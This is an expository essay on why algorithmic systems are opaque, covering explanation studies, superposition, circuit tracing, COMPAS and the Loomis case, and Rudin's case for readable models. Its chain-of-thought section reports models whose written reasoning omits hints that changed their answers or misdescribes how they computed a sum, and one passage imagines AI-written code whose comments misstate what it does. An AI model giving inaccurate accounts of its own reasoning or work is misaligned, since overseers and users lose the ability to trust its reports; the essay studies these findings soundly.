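An alternative to simplifying the explanation is to use a model simple enough to show people in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats. One group had no model, and the rest had the help of a linear formula. Some of these people saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of a flat, but both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

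People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature formula as a black box. One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula overpriced it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

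In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer made a difference. The harmful effect returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but essentially disappeared among those who were warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers had distracted people from the flat. They tested only one kind of model, on laypeople who received a fixed fee, so a trained loan officer might do better. But the results are good evidence that people can understand a model and still miss its errors.

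More recent work suggests that people can sometimes predict what a complex model will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to guess which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would have. When any of these conditions failed, their guesses were close to chance. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, while some of the unpredictable ones only counted words. A designer could therefore make a system easier to predict without simplifying its workings, although its users would still not know how it worked.

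The evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Professional training does not fully protect against this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's output with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, while experts tended to rely on it too little.

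The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only a model's answer recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation by a language model did so 47.5% of the time, still less than half. This second group was right on 72.5% of the questions, while the model alone was right on 60%. The explanation may have helped because people could check it against the question, whereas a refused applicant cannot check "length of residence" in the same way.

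### Experts in place of the public

Burrell's phrase "technical illiteracy" can sound as if the public is at fault for not learning to code. One could object that institutions cause the problem, since the bank chose to use software and could pay someone to explain it, while an applicant also faces scoring systems run by landlords, insurers and employers and cannot study them all. This is a good argument for making institutions pay for the remedy, but it does not refute Burrell's category, because training would help an applicant even if the applicant has no duty to get it.

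A common reply is that the public does not need to understand these systems as long as trusted experts do. Most people take medicines without knowing any pharmacology because they rely on doctors and regulators. An applicant could likewise rely on an auditor who has examined the bank's model and would have objected to anything improper.

This works only if the auditor has full access and can finish before the model changes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* notes that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. The auditor must be independent, which is difficult if the bank pays for the audit, and must be able to get problems fixed. The public also needs a way to recognise good auditors without being experts themselves. A record of past findings would help, and so would rival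 auditors with a reason to expose mistakes.

Competent experts can still serve the wrong interests. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) draws on the economist William Easterly's account of a "tyranny of experts" in development projects. In one of Easterly's cases, soldiers forced farmers in Uganda's Mubende district off their land because of a World Bank project intended to raise the region's income. Even if the experts' income forecasts had been right, the farmers would have needed a way to object. People who rely on experts to examine an algorithm likewise need a way to challenge the experts' conclusions, which requires an explanation they can follow.

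### Code that AI explains or writes

An applicant who has the bank's program can now ask a language model to explain it in plain words. This removes much of the need to read code, but the applicant then has to trust the model's explanation. Omissions are a particular danger, because an explanation that leaves out one of three reasons for a refusal may look just as convincing as a complete one. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looking for errors in AI systems' written reasoning were much better at detecting contradictions and fabrications than missing steps. People who agreed with the reasoning and trusted it more tended to detect fewer errors.

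The applicant can check some claims without reading any code. If the model attributes the refusal to debts, the applicant can run the program again with lower debts and see whether the result changes. This requires a working copy of the program and will not reveal every rule, but the applicant does not have to trust the model. Asking a second model is a weaker check, because both may make the same mistake.

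Engineers who supervise AI-written code have a different problem, since they may be able to understand any line but not have time to read them all. Suppose that AI agents write 20,000 lines a day and an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour (both numbers are invented). Reviewing everything would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight full-time engineers. More training would not help much, but more reviewers or less code would. If engineers stop reading and writing code regularly, they may also lose the skill, and then they would lack expertise in the ordinary sense.

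AI-written code can also mislead its human readers. An AI might add the comment "refuse if debts exceed half of income" above a line that refuses people at 40%. The program would run without an error, because the computer ignores comments. A hurried reviewer who read only the comments would be trusting the AI's description of its own work. Automated tests can catch such a mistake, but only if they include an applicant whose debts are between 40% and 50% of income. If an AI also wrote the tests, an engineer should at least read them.

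## Why learned models resist understanding, and whether they must

Burrell used two small models to explain inherent complexity, the opacity that remains for experts with full access. One recognises handwritten digits and the other filters spam. An expert can examine every weight in both.

### A network that reads digits

The digit network has 64 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel in an 8-by-8 image. Each input feeds all 25 hidden units, and each hidden unit feeds all 10 outputs, one for each digit. That makes 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights into the hidden layer and 25 × 10 = 250 out of it, or 1,850 altogether. (Such networks usually have one more number per unit, which raises or lowers its total.) The network's answer is the digit with the highest output.

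Someone explaining how to recognise an 8 might mention two loops, one above the other, but none of the 1,850 weights stands for a loop. Each weight into the hidden layer links one pixel to one unit, and even a short stroke covers several pixels. A whole hidden unit, with its 64 incoming weights, could in theory detect loops. But training adjusts the weights only to reduce mistakes in the ten outputs, so it does not favour dividing the task as a person would. One unit may respond to part of a loop and part of a diagonal, as long as other units compensate. Burrell noted that the network does not break the task into steps that make sense to people, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

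The order of the units means nothing either. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's answers unchanged, so 25 units can be ordered in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways without affecting how well the network reads digits. Retraining from different random starting weights usually produces a network with different units but similar accuracy.

An expert could still work through one image by hand in about five hours, at ten seconds per multiplication. She would then know exactly how the network computed "8", but only as a long list of sums over pixels.

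### A spam filter with 1,899 weights

The spam filter is simpler because it has no hidden units. It has a list of 1,899 words, each with one weight. It adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in a message, ignoring their order, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Words with positive weights, such as "our" (0.500810) and "click" (0.464474), count towards spam. The weight of "Nigeria" is -0.001861.

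Suppose the threshold is zero and a message contains "our", "click" and 60 everyday words that each have a weight of -0.02 (the message and the -0.02 weight are invented). The two suspicious words add 0.965 and the everyday words subtract 1.2, so the total is about -0.235 and the message gets through. If the sender deletes 12 of the everyday words, the total rises to 0.005 and the filter blocks the message. Each deletion raises the total by only 0.02, and both versions contain "our" and "click".

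A list of the words with the largest weights, a natural way to explain the filter, would include "our" and "click" for this message but none of the words whose removal changed the result. Readers would also be tempted to infer an idea that the filter doesn't contain, perhaps that spammers like to sound friendly.

The weight of "Nigeria" shows why reading weights one at a time can mislead. People recognise spam by its type, and one of the best-known types is the letter from a supposed Nigerian official with a fortune to share. Yet this filter treats the word as very slight evidence that a message is not spam, and "our" has about 269 times as much influence. The filter may still catch such letters. Training sets all the weights together, so "Nigeria" may have little weight because other words in those letters were already enough to identify them, or because the training messages rarely contained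 it, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints that people often combine. A model is inscrutable if a person cannot fully grasp how it works, and non-intuitive if a person can grasp its rules but not why they make sense. Burrell's spam filter is mostly non-intuitive. An expert can sort its weights, calculate what each word contributed, and find the smallest edit that would have changed the outcome, but may still have no idea why "our" is more suspicious than "click". The example therefore shows a mismatch with human reasoning rather than a model that nobody can follow.

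### How one unit takes part in many concepts

Large language models are inscrutable as well as non-intuitive, partly because of their size. Someone who read one weight per second would finish the digit network in about half an hour, but would need nearly 32,000 years for a model with a trillion weights. Even then, the reader would not understand the model, because of the way networks store concepts.

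A network may need to keep track of far more concepts than it has units. It can do so by recording each concept as a pattern across several units, with patterns sharing units. In an invented example, a network with two units records three concepts: dogs as (1, 0), tax as (-0.5, 0.87) and rain as (-0.5, -0.87). When a text mentions two concepts, the network adds their values unit by unit. A later layer tests for a concept by multiplying each unit's value by the matching value in that concept's pair and adding the results, and it treats any score above zero as a sign that the concept is present.

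| Text mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dogs score | Tax score | Rain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Tax | -0.5 | 0.87 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Dogs and tax | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system works for one or two concepts and fails when all three appear together, because their values cancel out. A network can tolerate this if most texts mention only a few of the concepts it tracks. But unit 1 now helps represent all three concepts, and tax depends on both units. Someone who sees only -0.5 in unit 1 cannot tell whether the text is about tax or rain. Real layers have thousands of units and can hold many more overlapping patterns.

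Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, cite it as a likely reason why a typical neuron, or unit, in a language model has many seemingly unrelated functions. But the overlap is a matter of degree. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found they could describe a model's computations about as concisely with its original neurons as with the cleaner components that researchers extract to replace them.

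Even if researchers separated the concepts perfectly, the weights would still be hard to read, because all the concepts pass through the same small set of units and so acquire accidental connections with one another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study by Anthropic, demonstrates this in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as direct connections between its words, positions, extracted concepts and outputs, which increased the number of weights to about 331 million. They examined how it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which it processes in pieces. After the piece "IN", the right continuation is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

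The model gets the word right because several paths contribute to each prediction, much as many words contribute to the spam filter's total. Each of the three main paths gives its highest score to something else ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. Looking up the largest weight would not have helped a reader understand this, because that weight belongs to a connection that does nothing useful.

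The researchers could identify the useful connections only by measuring their effects on real text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect hardly worsened the model's predictions, which means much of the apparent complexity was noise. The remaining useful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

### How much researchers can explain

Calling this complexity "inherent" could mean that nobody understands the model now, that nobody could with realistic amounts of time and money, or that nobody ever could. There is strong evidence for the first claim. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic wrote of its own systems that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". But researchers have begun to explain parts of these systems.

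The post accompanied the study by Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The researchers trained a replacement for the parts of the model whose neurons have mixed functions. The replacement used 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and discarded the weaker connections. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or adding features in that model and checking the effect on its output.

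In one case the researchers gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, although a more direct shortcut also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer, because the answer would not have changed in that way if the model had simply memorised a similar sentence.

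They also found signs of planning in rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features changed the line's final word. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from among these successes, and wrote that even these captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model. The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers fill the gaps with error terms they cannot interpret. The replacement also does not explain why the model's attention layers, which move information from one word to another, attend to some words and not others.

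Tools that reveal recognisable concepts may not help anyone predict a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools on unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with a tool for reading the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two models under study and three predicting agents.

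The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool's outputs stated this for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test excluded tools that alter a model's internal activity, the method Lindsey and colleagues used to confirm the Texas step, because such a tool could have revealed the answer directly. All three tools had previously helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Success with planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a tool can explain behaviour that arises by itself.

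*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets out the more demanding aim of understanding a whole network. One approach is to train models with few connections between their parts, so that people can follow each one. The essay suggests that better measures of interpretability could lead to "an interpretable GPT-1". OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 with about 117 million parameters, so even success would mean understanding a model thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones.

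### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Language models seem to offer an easier route to understanding, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought were faithful, meaning that it accurately described the causes of the answer, nobody would need to trace features.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) describes the experiment and repeats its design in *Lie to Me*. A model answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned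 the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. On average, models were least likely to mention a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). The exact rates depend on the method used to judge the text, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

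Reasoning models do better on these tests than models without such training, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). But a model may disclose only some of the influences on its answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A planted hint is an artificial influence, so these rates cannot be applied directly to ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests can also overstate how well a remedy works. Karvonen and colleagues cite a self-explanation training method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

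Models have also given unfaithful descriptions of their reasoning without planted hints. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, tracing shows that it partly relies on something like a lookup table, including features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding column by column and carrying the 1. Barez and colleagues also describe models that make a mistake in one step and later use the correct figure without comment. In their example, a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 but uses 13 when adding the sides together. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer.

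A language model can reach a correct answer for reasons other than the ones it writes down. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers tended to be less faithful to the written reasoning when the model was more uncertain, but that faithfulness had no consistent relation to correctness. A bank that found a language model's decisions accurate would therefore have learned little about whether the model's written reasons were the real ones.

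In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's final answer. They stopped small models at each step of a mathematical problem, let them continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that proportion when the step is included. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same because both suggested there might be an error. The first made no difference to the proportion, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models given only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far from perfectly.

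When one model used its reasoning mode, the share of solutions that were likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. That conclusion seems too strong, because each of the 50 continuations also contained written reasoning. The experiment shows that no particular step was decisive, but the model may still have needed to write some steps.

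How much the text matters probably depends on how hard the problem is. Du and colleagues found fewer decisive steps in easy problems than in hard ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, also concludes that the text's role depends on difficulty. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text is part of the computation and a reader can learn more from it. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be useful for spotting misbehaviour even if it is incomplete.

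*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) objects to treating the text as the model's own reasoning, since the text is a product of the computation. It borrows from the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Someone inside a language model would likewise see units and connections, but no sentences. This is true, but it does not rule out faithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the important causes and describe correctly how they relate, not to repeat every internal step. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be a reasonably faithful explanation of the earlier example, although no such sentence exists inside the model.

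### What people could learn with more effort

Whether anyone can understand a model in practice depends heavily on what they want to know. Researchers can often find out by experiment which part of a prompt caused an answer, without knowing anything about the model's insides. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that does this by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a piece of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

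Each of these investigations cost about $1 to $2, so a developer could afford thousands. Because an AI agent did the work, the shortage of human hours is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. But the agent has to think of the right edit, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of its broader explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Knowing that the names mattered also doesn't explain how the model turned them into a false range.

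Understanding everything a large model does is a much harder goal. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* considers it infeasible for even a person with the necessary training to examine all the units and weights. Systems built without machine learning can also be too large to understand. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of interacting rules can exceed human understanding even when people wrote every one. But a programmer can at least look up what each rule was for, which isn't possible with individual weights because nobody chose a purpose for them.

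It is therefore reasonable to say that no person could in practice understand a whole large language model with the methods of 2026. The evidence does not show that this will still be true in ten years. Feature extraction and circuit tracing are recent methods, and researchers have used each to answer some questions that they could not answer by reading the weights.

### Arguments that some opacity is permanent

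*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* makes the stronger claim that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are also opaque in principle. One reason it gives is that the mathematics governing a system may not yet be known, but that mathematics could be discovered later. Another is that learning systems determine part of their own program without a person overseeing the process. That explains why nobody knows the program at first, but people can study things they did not design. The strongest reason is that a model's layers may have meanings that humans cannot identify. This may be true of some layers, but the fact that nobody has identified a layer's meaning so far does not prove that nobody can.

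*Brokerage in the Black Box* calls opacity a lasting, structural property of large models and argues that explanations simple enough for people to understand leave out much of the mechanism, while people cannot follow explanations that are faithful to it. Many explanations do have this problem, including the list of top words in the spam filter. But a simplification can omit most of a mechanism and still be right about the causes that matter, as the Texas example shows. Researchers have to find out for each behaviour whether a short and accurate explanation exists. Some behaviours may have none, because the output may depend on thousands of small influences that no summary captures.

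Müller has a better argument for permanent ignorance, but his deep opacity concerns what future methods might extract from a dataset. Only a dataset that contained no information could be proven to reveal nothing about anyone. The same argument applies to a model's weights, which may retain details of the people in its training data. It does not apply to how a model produces an answer, because new methods of analysis would reduce uncertainty about that, whereas they create the uncertainty about data.

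Careful design can limit even the problem with data. Müller describes a survey in which half of the respondents, chosen by coin toss, answer at random and the rest answer truthfully. If 60% of all respondents say yes to a sensitive question, the researcher can assume that about half of the random group did and work out that about 70% of the truthful group did too. No individual answer reveals much about the person who gave it, and future analysis cannot recover the truth about that person because the data never contained it.

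Another argument, from computer science, is that being certain about how a model behaves may take too much computation. A unit in a network can act as a logical operation. For example, a unit with two inputs of 0 or 1, two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 switches on only if both inputs are 1, which makes it an "and". Other weights and thresholds produce "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Checking whether a loan model would ever approve someone with a previous default can then amount to checking whether any combination of facts makes a complicated formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the formula grows.

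The same difficulty affects explanations. Suppose a bank says that an applicant's debts alone were enough for a refusal, whatever the other facts. To guarantee this, someone must show that no combination of the other facts would have led to approval. Sixty yes-or-no facts have more than 10¹⁸ combinations. The equivalent check is easy for the spam filter, because an expert can take each word separately, assume whatever would most help the message get through, and add up the weights. This method fails in a network with hidden units, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others.

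The argument shows that there is probably no efficient way to find guaranteed explanations for every possible network. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is a hard case, or rule out explanations without a guarantee, such as one that has no exceptions among a million realistic test applicants. A computer could also finish the search given enough time, so the obstacle is practical, however large. Young also cites Tanneru and colleagues (2024) for the view that faithful written reasoning is inherently hard to achieve and verify, but that doesn't mean it is impossible.

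These arguments make it unlikely that anyone will have an account of a large model that is complete, certain and short enough for a person to take in, but they do not prove that how a model reaches its outputs must remain unknown.

### Inscrutability as a designer's choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, he says, and whoever puts it to use has decided it is good enough for that purpose. They must have had reasons, which others can examine. A bank can explain what its scoring model is for, which alternatives it rejected, how it tested the model and what level of error it accepted. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from a system's inputs and results. Kroll gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica investigated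 it and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll responds to Burrell's claim that complexity causes opacity by arguing that complexity is also a choice, since engineers in fields such as aviation give strong guarantees about very complicated systems. He accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand, and that mathematics limits what anyone can find out by analysing a program. But he thinks designers can avoid these limits by building systems that are easier to examine. He calls it malpractice for them to apply machine learning to whatever data they have when they cannot say what the result measures.

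This argument is persuasive about responsibility. A bank that uses a model it cannot explain chose to use it, and should not be able to treat the model's mistakes as outside its control. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that relies on how well applicants dress. Nice clothes may be a sign of income, but they do not make anyone more likely to repay, and a careful review would reject such a model without examining its weights. Cofone takes a similar position in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, describing an American health insurer's program that predicted how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to an investigation by the news site STAT, managers set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predictions. People decided to give the program's output that much authority, regardless of how it worked internally.

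Kroll's argument is weaker as an answer to Burrell because he partly changes the question. An applicant who asks why a model refused them wants to know about one decision, and the bank's design documents and error rates may not explain it. Kroll accepts this but argues that a right to individual explanations is the wrong remedy, partly because it does nothing about unfairness to whole groups. That is a view about what the law should require, and it doesn't make the individual decision any less opaque.

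The comparison with aviation is also limited, because engineers design an aircraft from parts whose functions they know, so they can work out how a fault in one will affect the rest. Developers of a language model have no list of parts with known functions, which is why Anthropic's researchers had to discover the Texas step by experiment. Nor did anyone at Google specify that Gemma should misread a range when programmers use the names "max" and "min". Testing revealed the problem, as Kroll would expect, but only after the model had it.

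Kroll's approach is especially hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list every use and so cannot test the model against a complete specification. A bank that adopts the model for lending can test it for that narrower task. The bank can also use something else, so if a readable formula would score applicants equally well, Kroll is right that the bank chose not to understand its system. No readable formula can yet hold a conversation or write a program, so for those tasks people must either use a model that nobody fully understands or do without one.

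## Cases that separate the three causes, and cases that mix them

Most real systems are opaque for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. A few come close to isolating a single cause. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps a fairly simple formula secret. SpamAssassin, a spam filter, has public code, so it is opaque mainly to people who can't read code. Anyone can download the weights of some large language models, but nobody can fully explain how those models work.

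### COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. Its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in La Crosse, Wisconsin, brought the best-known challenge to that secrecy. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the state supreme court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

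Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three scales, which covered pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone is imprisoned or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

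Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how Northpointe calculated it. Bradley replied that Loomis could at least check what went into it, because the report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 previous arrests. If the correct number had been ten, Loomis could have pointed out the mistake, but nobody in the courtroom could have said whether correcting it would lower his score.

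The court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS as long as it is not the deciding factor. It also required reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the score for Wisconsin's population, that some studies question its treatment of minorities, and that such tools need regular adjustment. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

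Northpointe has said that every agency using COMPAS can see its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that "agency" does not include the person being scored. They also cite law professor Brandon Garrett's observation that the judge in such a case understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

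### How simple COMPAS probably is

COMPAS is a clear case of deliberate withholding only if experts would understand the formula once they saw it. The company's own statements suggest that they would. Its guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

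This has the same form as the simplest loan-scoring formulas. The weights are secret, and so is the way questionnaire answers combine into the last three terms. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says most of them assess what help a defendant needs, and the risk score has "six inputs only". An input can combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violence score. They also report that the company described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum into a probability. Experts designed COMPAS from criminological research rather than training it on data, although it often comes up in debates about machine learning.

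Several researchers have also shown that very short formulas predict about as well as COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with untrained people and with a formula that used only two facts. According to IEEE Spectrum, 400 online workers each read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a pool of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

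| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody reoffends | None | 52% |
| Individual workers, on average | Short description | 62% |
| COMPAS | Questionnaire and criminal record | 65% |
| Workers' pooled answers | Short description | 67% |
| Two-fact formula | Age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

The figure for the two-fact formula comes from Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

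*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin co-wrote, reached a similar result with a program called CORELS. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The researchers set λ to 0.005, so the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of such a list:

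1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In ten rounds of testing on defendants left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using such a list in court, but anyone can see its faults. For example, the first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record.

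equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their formula on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The CORELS tests avoid that problem, although their data also came from a single county. COMPAS had a similar weakness in Wisconsin, where nobody had validated it when the court used it to help sentence Loomis. equivant also argued that similar accuracy confirms that COMPAS works. Perhaps it does, but that is no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

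But overall accuracy is a crude measure. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced Dressel and Farid's main result and then tried to predict arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to have. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In data on a different risk tool, the LSI-R, the half of offenders whom laypeople rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a logistic regression using the same detailed descriptions as the laypeople. This undermines the popular conclusion that risk formulas are no better than untrained people, but it supports the case for simple formulas, because the regression ranked people better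 when it had more facts about them and was still a weighted sum that an expert could read.

COMPAS therefore passes the removal test for deliberate withholding, as far as outsiders can tell. If equivant published the weights and the scoring of each question, a defendant might need help with the arithmetic, but an expert witness could recalculate the score and see how much each answer mattered.

### Rudin's argument that complexity is often unnecessary

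Drawing on cases like COMPAS, Rudin argues that people should use a readable model for important decisions from the start, instead of accepting a black box and building a second model to explain it. They commonly accept the black box because they assume that a model must be complicated to be accurate. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and if it always matched, it could replace the black box.

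The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough, and Rudin offers some evidence of this from outside criminal justice. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead built a readable model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin also suggests why this might happen often. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. She calls these nearly-best models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Even if this conjecture is true, finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expertise. CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data, but only because its designers had found ways to rule out most of the possible lists without checking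 them.

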